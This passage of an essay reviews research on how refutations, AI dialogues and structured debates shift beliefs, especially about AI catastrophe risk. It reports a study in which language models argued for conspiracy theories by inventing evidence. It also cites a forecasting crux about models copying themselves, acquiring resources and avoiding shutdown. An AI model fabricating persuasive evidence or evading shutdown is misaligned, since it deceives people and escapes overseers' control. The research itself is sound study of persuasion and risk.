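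The replies may not have justified a full recovery, so a partial one doesn't necessarily mean that people move too little. Another 18 people rated the conclusions of the objections, such as the claim that the battery is working, on a seven-point scale where 4 means "as false as true". The replies lowered these ratings only from 5.1 to 4.1. A person who is 63% sure that a reply succeeds should recover 63% of the loss, by the same averaging that brought an earlier reader back to 9.1% instead of 10%. The comparison is rough because ratings are not probabilities, but it gives no sign that people were too stubborn.

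The incomplete recovery seems to be reliable. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the experiment online in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*. Among the 103 people who finished it, the average rating fell from 5.61 for the argument alone to 5.21 after the objection and reply. Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that hearing one objection makes people stop suppressing others of their own. If so, people who see the argument, objection and reply all at once should give higher ratings, because no new objection interrupts them. A second group saw all three at once, and their average was 5.12, no higher than the first group's 5.21.

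Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues think some participants may have understood the statements differently from the experimenters. "The battery is working" and "the battery is not working" contradict each other, and a reader may see no reason to prefer the later one. The exchange would then be more like Jones and Smith disagreeing about the rain than like Simon exposing an incompetent ornithologist.

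In a second experiment, with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues gave some participants two contradictory replies to an objection that relied on Cody being a bird. One reply was that Cody is a rabbit, and the other that Cody is a cat. Together they restored as much confidence as a single reply did, which is reasonable, since Cody is not a bird in either case. Similarly, two critics of a proposed ban on AI research could together weaken someone's faith in it even if they disagreed about why it would fail.

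Rahwan and colleagues advise designers of arguing software to avoid bringing up objections, even ones the software can answer. This seems to conflict with O'Keefe's finding, but the audiences were different. The participants in Dubai had no doubts about Alex's car until the experimenters raised them. An imperfect reply to an objection leaves people less confident if they had never considered the objection, but it can reassure those who were already worried about it. A web page that rebuts twenty objections to AI catastrophe will have readers of both kinds, and could lower the credence of those who had thought of only two or three of the objections.

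### Looking for a flaw and failing to find one

The psychologists Derek Rucker and Richard Petty reported in 2004 that people who tried and failed to find fault with a strong message became more certain of their new opinion than people who had only read and thought about it.

The effect can reverse when the message fails to persuade. *Resisting persuasion by counterarguing*, a chapter on this research, explains that people who argue against a message and keep their opinion are sometimes more confident of it afterwards and sometimes less. In four further experiments, people who thought they had argued badly became less certain of the opinion they had kept and were easier to persuade the next time. So a sceptic who still says after a debate that AI is safe may be less sure of it than before.

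How much confidence a failed search for flaws justifies depends on who searched and for how long. An engineer who can't fault the argument for AI catastrophe after a week has better grounds for confidence than a layperson who can't fault it after five minutes, but both may feel they tried about equally hard.

### Inoculation

The social psychologist William McGuire used refutation to protect beliefs that people already held. In the early 1960s he and his colleagues chose truisms, such as the advice to brush your teeth after every meal, which nearly all participants accepted and had rarely heard disputed. Some participants read arguments supporting the truism. Others read weak attacks on it along with refutations. When both groups later read a stronger attack, those who had read the refutations kept more of their original belief. McGuire called this inoculation, because a weak dose of the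 opposing case had built resistance to a strong one.

The protection also worked against attacks that the earlier material had not mentioned. This is useful for defending a true belief, but hard to justify as reasoning. Someone who has seen three poor objections refuted has learned something about those three, and perhaps a little about how good the critics are, but almost nothing about a fourth objection that rests on different evidence.

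A list of rebuttals may therefore make readers more resistant to further objections than the rebuttals justify. Readers who have watched PauseAI answer six objections may be less willing to consider a seventh, even if it is sound. A sceptic who refutes film plots could make an audience resistant to the basic argument in the same way. The strength of this effect is uncertain because McGuire's participants had never needed to defend the truisms he tested, whereas people with an opinion about AI catastrophe usually know that others disagree.

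### Answering people's own reasons

Writers of general messages have to guess what their audience is thinking. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) avoided this by asking people first. Their American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers gave all this to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, and told it to argue against the theory. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

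The conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Belief had not measurably risen again after ten days or two months. In the first experiment, 27% of those who argued with the model ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The conversation did not detectably reduce belief among the few who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme.

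The journal *Science* later warned readers about the paper's data. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues published corrected data covering 2,044 believers, and they still report a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

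A 20% reduction would take someone from a rating of 80 to 64. If these ratings are credences, the odds that the theory is true fall from 4:1 to about 1.8:1, a likelihood ratio of 4/9. The whole conversation had about the same effect as learning one fact that is 2.25 times as probable if the theory is false as if it is true. Judged by the truth about the theories, this change in belief is far too small.

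The restoration rule gives a less clear answer. It requires believers to return to the credence they would have had without the evidence that the model refuted, and the researchers did not measure that credence. A person who falls only to 64 may have other evidence that never came up, or may not fully trust a chatbot. They may also have confabulated the evidence they gave.

Sacha Altay and colleagues had tried something similar in 2022 with genetically modified food, using a chatbot that gave prepared replies to common objections. Participants who read the replies became much more favourable to the technology, and those who had been most hostile changed the most. The chatbot let people choose the objections that concerned them, but it did no better than a page listing all the objections and replies.

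### What does the work

*Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conspiracy conversation on 1,297 participants to find out which features mattered. The effect persisted through most of the changes. According to Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, such conversations work mainly by providing relevant facts and evidence. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, summarised by ScienceUpFirst in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human, so the novelty of arguing with a machine doesn't seem to explain the effect.

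Specific facts seem to counter conspiracy theories better than general advice does. PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz in which checking dates, timelines and numbers worked better than urging people to be sceptical. Offering another explanation of the events also helped.

The conspiracy experiments are a poor test of undercutting refutations, because a model that explains what brought down a building also supplies evidence for a rival account.

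The experiments also don't show that people held their belief because of the reasons they gave. The model answered those reasons but also brought in other facts, and either could have caused the change. To separate them, a researcher could give half the participants replies to the evidence they had mentioned, and the other half equally good replies to evidence they hadn't. If the stated reasons matter, the first group's belief should change more.

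The effect lasts longer in some studies than in others. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024) tested a fact check of the claim that immigration from the European Union hurts Britain's National Health Service. The 1,841 participants corrected their beliefs after reading the fact check, but the correction had worn off by the follow-up survey. The fact check offered an alternative explanation, so offering one is not enough to make a change last. Eight minutes of argument about a person's own evidence may be enough, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

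### Attitude roots

The psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding argued in 2017 that people's objections to science come from "attitude roots", such as fears, worldviews, vested interests and a sense of who they are. Someone who dislikes government regulation, for instance, may come to doubt the climate science that seems to call for it. Hornsey and Fielding doubt that refuting this person's objections would address the underlying dislike, and they expect the person to raise new ones. They recommend identifying the root and choosing arguments that fit it, for example by telling this person about market solutions to climate change.

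Facts have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even when the beliefs were tied to people's identities. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found reductions in an experiment with 1,224 people. Many psychologists believe that conspiracy theories satisfy a need for certainty or control, but if such needs were all that mattered, facts should have had no effect.

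Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, came closer to testing Hornsey and Fielding's advice. They recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 American election. One version of the AI conversation was tailored to each person's claim, and another to the person's values. Both reduced belief, with no significant difference between them. Both also checked the facts, so the experiment shows only that appealing to values added little to a factual reply.

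The idea of attitude roots better explains the belief that remains. Costello and colleagues found that the effect shrank to 5.8 points among people who said their conspiracy theory was extremely important to their view of the world. Across all participants, about four-fifths of the original belief remained after the conversation. Roots could account for some of that, but so could unmentioned evidence and distrust of the model. Everyone in these studies had also agreed to take part in a paid survey, and people with the deepest roots may be the least willing to argue.

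### Whether people move too little or too much

The closest thing to a test of the restoration rule on beliefs people care about is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked people for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Language models then argued against the theory with some participants and for it with others, inventing evidence where necessary. Afterwards, the researchers told those who had heard the case for the theory that the model had misled them, and each false claim was refuted in a second conversation.

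The table shows how far average ratings were from their starting point at each stage, with the car-battery experiment for comparison.

| Experiment | After the first challenge or false case | After the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rahwan and colleagues: objection, then reply (scale of 1 to 7) | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| Costello and colleagues: false case from a model without safeguards, then correction (0 to 100) | +13.6 | −5.8 |
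| Costello and colleagues: false case from a standard model, then correction (0 to 100) | +11.9 | −3.2 |

The car-battery participants' beliefs did not fully return to their starting level, while the misled participants' beliefs fell 5.8 points below theirs. If the corrections had only removed the false evidence, belief should have returned to its starting level, zero on this scale, and that drop would be too large. But the drop may have been reasonable, because the corrections also contained real evidence against the theories, nearly all of which were false. Someone who expected a good case for a theory and then learned that the model had to make one up has a further reason to doubt it.

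So there is usually a decent explanation when people move less or more than the rule predicts, and the experiments give little support to the idea that people ignore replies. A more serious problem is that people respond to bad arguments almost as readily as to good ones. In the first of the four experiments, which had 1,092 participants, the model without safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against them, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also rated its arguments as stronger when it was promoting a conspiracy theory. Scott Alexander described this situation, in which being convinced is almost no evidence of who is right.

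Some results suggested that the truth had an advantage. Among people who heard arguments against the theories, 16% changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. When the researchers told a standard model to use only accurate arguments, its case for the theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its case against them still lowered belief by 11. A rule against making things up therefore seems to weaken the worse case more than the better one, although an advocate can't tell from an audience's reaction whether a reply was sound.

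### From settled facts to an unsettled forecast

A model's arguments about the Moon landings can draw on photographs and rock samples. An advocate arguing that people couldn't switch off a dangerous AI system can cite test results and theoretical arguments, but there is no record of how such an attempt turned out.

The closest experiments concern events so recent that little was known about them. Costello and colleagues ran one with 472 people in the days after a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 people after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants suspected a conspiracy. Talking to a language model about their theory lowered their belief in it by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did, roughly half the effect in the original study. It also lowered belief more than reading a list of the known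 facts did.

Because few facts were known about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and urging people not to draw conclusions early. Belief in a conspiracy fell, but trust in the official explanation, which barely existed yet, did not detectably rise. Similarly, ruling out one way AI could turn out safe mostly raises the probability of the other ways.

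Urging caution is also less useful to someone who argues that AI catastrophe is likely. A lack of evidence for a plot is a good reason to doubt there was one, but if nobody knows how advanced AI systems will behave, that is a reason to doubt confident predictions of safety and disaster equally.

Any effect on people's other beliefs is uncertain too. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, another man allegedly planned to shoot him. Participants who had argued with the model about the first attempt had about half the odds of thinking the truth about the second would stay hidden. But arguing about Kirk's death had no detectable effect on what people believed about a shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later. So refuting one objection to AI catastrophe may not weaken the others.

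Another difference is that most of these experiments tested attempts to talk people out of an extraordinary claim, while someone who warns of AI catastrophe is usually trying to talk people into one. The conversations that promoted conspiracy theories did raise belief, but their participants started out undecided, with an average belief of about 55. A rise from 55 to 69 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, which would take a person who gives AI catastrophe 5% to just under 9%. The model limited to accurate arguments raised belief by 4.6 points, equivalent to a rise from 5% to 6%. It was mostly defending falsehoods, so an advocate with a sound case might do better, but even a successful conversation could leave a sceptic saying that catastrophe is very unlikely.

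## Studies of why people disagree about AI risk

In 2023, 22 forecasters and researchers who disagreed about AI catastrophe spent eight weeks studying each other's arguments, and their estimates hardly moved. The replies to the objections they raised may not have refuted them, or the two sides may have started so far apart that even good replies could not bring them together. Both explanations fit the results at least as well as the possibility that the objections were never the real reasons for the participants' beliefs.

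### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It gave specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events, incentives to share persuasive arguments about the greatest dangers to humanity. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a wider category of AI-caused catastrophes, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Specialists were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was much larger for AI.

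Neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do over the next few years but still disagreed about extinction. Some of their near-term forecasts were soon out of date.

Some readers thought this was an unfair test. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments for AI extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Other critics complained that discussion had dwindled and that few of the specialists seemed to know much about machine learning. If the critics were right, the doubters had not heard good answers to their objections, and a longer, better-organised debate should have shifted their views.

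### Eight weeks of argument

FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to decide together what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

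The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. FRI found them mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on the case for AI risk, and most attended question sessions with experts from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both tried to summarise the other's view and find cruxes. Participants also argued in an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on all this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

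| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI beats people at mental work in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
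| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Little of this small change in estimates came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one cited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

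The study's definition of an existential catastrophe is narrower than most. It covers extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left most people alive and prosperous would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think such a takeover more likely than a catastrophe as FRI defined it. Anyone who considers a permanent loss of human control a catastrophe in itself would not call that a fall in the risk.

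In odds, the median sceptic started at 1 to 999 and the median concerned participant at 1 to 3, so a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to move from one to the other. If she heard eight independent replies and each doubled her odds, she would go from 0.1% to 20%, where the concerned group finished. After four replies she would have reached only 1.6%, and an advocate would still think that nothing could persuade her. The sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of only 1.2 over the eight weeks.

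### How Rosenberg and colleagues scored cruxes

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that would or would not happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on four questions. For each, they gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then worked out what the person must believe about the other outcome. Yael, as they call one concerned participant, gave catastrophe 22.9%. She thought a certain event had a 31.5% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 30.5%. By conservation of expected evidence:

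22.9% = 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × x

This gives x = 19.4%, her estimate if the event does not happen.

They then gave each question two scores. Its "value of information" is how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate, with both possible answers weighted by their probability. Its "value of discrimination" is how much the answer should shrink the disagreement between two people, weighted in the same way. A question can score low because its answer would hardly matter or because everybody is already nearly sure of the answer.

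The best question for bringing the sides together concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Would METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory? Out of 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this was the best question for 49. Yael and a sceptic called Blake were the median pair:

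| | Blake | Yael | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining their two forecasts gives the finding a probability of about 22%, so the expected gap once they know the answer is:

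0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is one point less than before, a reduction of a little under 5% of the gap. On the study's own measure, which uses a logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%. If testers found the abilities, Blake and Yael would be further apart than before. The gap is likely to narrow only because Yael would worry less if testers found nothing.

A figure as low as five per cent is almost inevitable, even if nobody is being stubborn. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will ever raise her estimate to 1%. And, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, if two people both expected one question to settle most of their disagreement, they would probably disagree less already.

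The score also doesn't show how far some answers would move people. The median sceptic said that the METR finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 10. They thought the finding had only a 1% chance of occurring, so it contributes little to an average, but it would move them far more than eight weeks of argument did. Several such findings together might move them further, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations.

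Many topics that people argue about turned out not to be cruxes. The median person on each side said their estimate would not change if American economic growth averaged 4% a year or more until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before release. The same was true if researchers published four examples of AI models pursuing the intermediate goals that Bostrom's thesis predicts, although both groups considered that thesis important. One concerned participant thought such examples would be too easy to produce.

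Participants disagreed about whether catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said it would be more likely, eight said less likely, and four said the growth would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI productive enough to cause such growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous, while others reasoned that such growth would mean people had learned to control the AI.

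### What the two groups disagreed about

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments for each side. Each group's account of the other's case closely matched what the other group wrote itself. Blake, arguing on the other side's behalf, even complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". Some participants still felt misunderstood, and a person can list an argument without grasping its force. But ignorance of the other side's case can't explain much of a gap this large.

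The sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100 about as confidently as the concerned group did, so they weren't relying on the simplest version of the plateau objection either. They thought a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind. They also doubted that AI systems would want to kill everyone. When concerned participants argued that an advanced system would do so to remove a threat or to use the Earth's resources, Blake replied that people kill the cockroaches in their homes, but nobody in their right mind tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth.

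Rosenberg and colleagues saw more general differences behind these particular points, including how far to trust an argument with many steps. The sceptics thought that theories usually don't hold up in reality, while the concerned group was more willing to follow a chain of reasoning to an unfamiliar conclusion. Both groups knew that an outcome is less likely the more separate conditions it requires, and each used this against the other's view. One participant, Teshi, described the sceptics as assuming success unless a series of things goes wrong, and the concerned group as assuming failure unless a series of things goes right.

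The groups also started from different ideas of what normally happens. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so it would be extraordinary for humans to die out after lasting hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and thought the claim that people would survive alongside something much more intelligent was the extraordinary one.

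Among questions with an answer by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster from the tournament came to put AI extinction at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers would not change their estimates. One of them, Gus, said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Learning the answer would, in expectation, widen the gap between the median pair by about 10%.

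This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. That is sensible for someone who can't check every argument, and it resembles Scott Alexander's deference to archaeologists. An advocate who persuades a few superforecasters may therefore sway others who have never read the argument, but persuading more alignment researchers would change the minds of almost none of the sceptics.

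### Three explanations for the lack of movement

If the stated objections were not what kept the sceptics' estimates low, answering them would have had little effect. Rosenberg and colleagues take this possibility seriously and cite the research on motivated reasoning. The study also gives some reason to doubt people's accounts of what would change their estimates. Concerned participants mostly did not expect new AI policies to change their estimates much, yet growing official interest in AI risk led three of them to lower their estimates within weeks, one from 60% to 30%. When FRI asked the concerned participants to imagine two incidents in which AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people, their median estimate of catastrophe was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour.

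The sceptics' cruxes fit the objections they gave. They said that killing everyone is hard, and one of their most informative questions was whether technology capable of causing extinction would probably exist by 2100. They also said that nobody had seen AI systems seek power, and another of their most informative questions was whether developers would have to disable an expensive system because it had sought power. This match is some evidence that the objections weren't excuses, though not strong evidence, since someone who invents a reason can also invent a crux to go with it.

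The simplest explanation is that nobody refuted the objections. Several of them were about a lack of evidence. The sceptics saw no real examples and no convincing reason to think that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and more theoretical argument was unlikely to answer that. Many of the replies could at best undercut an objection. When Blake argued from how slowly the world usually changes, Wesley, a concerned participant, replied that past cases are a poorer guide to AI than to most subjects. If Wesley is right, Blake has less reason to be confident of safety, but that gives him no reason to expect a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues remark that participants learned little new about what will happen with AI "from mere discussions and reading comments online".

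Different starting points could have kept the groups apart even if the replies were sound, because two people can give a piece of evidence the same weight and still be far apart, as Alice and Bob were in the earlier example. Both groups may have reasoned well in that sense, but they can't both be well calibrated about the same event. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, because most evidence on forecasting skill comes from predictions about the next two years. The sceptics also disagreed among themselves by more than their shared assumptions can explain. Their final estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000, and the highest was close to the concerned group's lowest, 2.4%.

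Unrefuted objections and different starting points together seem enough to explain the result. We don't know whether some of the objections were also confabulated, because FRI never removed an objection while keeping everything else the same. Small changes in belief are also common in studies of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration said beliefs had changed, while 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated.

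The way FRI chose participants made agreement even less likely. The sceptics had already been through one persuasion tournament and ended it with forecasts below 1%, so FRI had in effect selected people whom the usual arguments don't move. The concerned participants were recommended as good advocates for their view. With 22 people, many of the differences between cruxes could be due to chance, and questions that end in 2030 provide only limited evidence about 2100. The study is good evidence of how experienced opponents argue, but poor evidence of how people respond when they first hear the case.

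### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares surveyed a more typical audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

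Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered the same survey before and after. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer twice. How much they changed depended on how much they already knew:

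| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

Conservation of expected evidence predicts a pattern like this, because people who have followed the debate for years already know roughly what Soares will say. Familiarity was unrelated to people's estimates before the event, so the newcomers did not move further because they had started lower. But they may have moved further because they held their opinions loosely or deferred to a confident speaker. After an hour in which one side had an expert advocate, their confidence in their own estimates rose more than anyone else's. Only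 two of the ten experts changed their answers, which is too few to interpret.

Kestin and Soares report that their data are 3,734 times as probable under their best hypothesis as under chance. Nobody should multiply their odds that the arguments caused the change by this likelihood ratio. Kestin and Soares chose the hypothesis after seeing the data, to fit it as closely as possible. For example, all nine people with little familiarity who moved went up. The probability of that is 1 in 512 if upward and downward moves are equally likely, and 1 if every move has to be upward, so the ratio is 512. The figure shows that something other than chance was moving people upward, which could have been Soares's answers or the wish to please a speaker who was still in the room.

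The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody measured whether the change lasted. The speaker was also one of the paper's two authors, and the audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title. The event probably changed what people reported, but it is unclear which part of it did so, because the survey had no questions about which objections people had come with or whether they had heard a good answer.

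The effect was also modest. A rise from 50.5% to 56.9% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which would raise a 5% credence in AI catastrophe to 6.4%.

### Showing people arguments one at a time

AI Impacts came closer to testing individual arguments. It had published a list of ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, only one of which concerns misaligned agents, with selected counterarguments beneath each. It then polled members of the American public on the arguments, partly to see whether those its writers found weakest would also fail to convince other people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the exercise "small and scrappy" and its first results very confusing. AI Impacts ended up running four versions of the poll.

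PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated summary, gives the main figures, which are best treated as provisional. When the roughly 570 participants saw an argument together with counterarguments, they lowered their estimate of the risk more often than they raised it. When they saw the argument alone, they were slightly more likely to raise it, and the average increase was 1.3%. Both their first estimate and how much it changed depended on whether they answered by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button.

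One would expect this from the research on persuasive messages, because AI Impacts raised the counterarguments without answering them. Like the Harvard survey, the poll measures how an argument changes people's answers, but not what they believed beforehand or why. A change of about one per cent is weak evidence for any conclusion if the shape of the answer box can also shift an estimate.

### Which objections AI experts accept

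Severin Field approached the question from the other direction, asking experts which objections they agreed with. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. The statements they rated came largely from objections in 42 interviews with AI researchers. The proportions who agreed were:

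- Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated: 43%.
- Artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that does science better than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about: 42%.
- Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own: 37%.
- People can always just turn an AI system off if it behaves badly: 35%.

Yet 77% also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some respondents must therefore have thought the risks were both exaggerated and worth worrying about. Those views are consistent, but an advocate who heard only the objection that the risks are exaggerated would not guess the second.

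The objections tended to go together. People who thought AI systems would be tools were also more likely to think the risks overstated and the off switch reliable. Field describes two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. If a general outlook produces the particular objections, refuting one of them may not change the outlook. But the correlation doesn't show that an outlook produces the objections, because it would also appear if people had reached each opinion separately and one led logically to another. For example, a tool with no goals has no reason to resist an off switch.

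Field's best-known finding is that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but about another 16% knew a little about it.) Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought one could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and states as a finding that experts' disagreement "follows partly" from how much they have encountered these ideas.

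Respondents to Field's survey who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The survey also doesn't show that learning about the concept changed anyone's mind, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* quotes a description of how this could work, in which only people persuaded by the first arguments go on to hear the deeper ones, so believers find that nearly everyone who knows the subject agrees with them. About 9% of Field's respondents were also safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry about the risk because it is their job.

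One part of the survey tested whether reading about AI changes people's opinions of the risk. Field randomly assigned respondents to read a short passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents then rated the same statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and even very different passages had similar effects. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of doubt, one might expect a larger rise. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued after it, or about 22 for each passage. A test that small could reliably detect only a large effect, so the result is evidence against the idea that a page of argument transforms experts' opinions, but it is little evidence about the effect of a course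 of study.

The ratings record whether people agree with an objection, which is weaker evidence of why they hold their view than a reason they offer unprompted. A researcher who ticks "agree" beside the off-switch objection may never have thought about it before. In that case, refuting it would change their survey answer but not their estimate of the risk.

### Arguments on a podcast

Koçak and colleagues analysed conversations from Lex Fridman's podcast, where guests, including leading AI researchers and critics, explain their views at length and choose their own reasons. The researchers used an automated method to sort each side's premises into definitions, facts, causal claims and moral judgements, and to find where optimists and pessimists begin to disagree. They found that the disagreement is mostly about causes and predictions, including what intelligence is and whether people can control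 it, rather than morality. They think FRI's adversarial collaboration suggests the same.

The agreement between the two studies is some evidence about the content of the debate, because one used private discussions among 22 people and the other used public speech, but it isn't evidence about what causes the speakers' beliefs, and Koçak and colleagues don't claim that it is. A guest on a popular podcast chooses arguments that will sound good to a large audience, and someone whose real motive was loyalty to an employer or dislike of "doomers" would still have to talk about causes and predictions to be taken seriously. But a prediction can turn out to be wrong whatever the person's motive for making it, so an advocate can cite failed predictions as well as make arguments.

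## When events refute an objection

An event can settle a question that argument leaves open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (October 2025) reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. This showed that Silver's prediction was false without anyone having to find the flaw in his reasoning.

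A skilled advocate can produce a convincing reply to most objections, even sound ones, so one more reply is weak evidence. An event such as AI matching the superforecasters is stronger evidence because advocates don't control when it happens. An event can also eliminate an objection, whereas most replies only undercut one. People who distrust their own judgement of arguments can often check a result without following the reasoning on either side.

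Advocates still choose which events to mention, and AI companies choose which results to announce, so a list of AI's successes is also filtered evidence. An event is most informative if somebody named it in advance, with a date and a probability.

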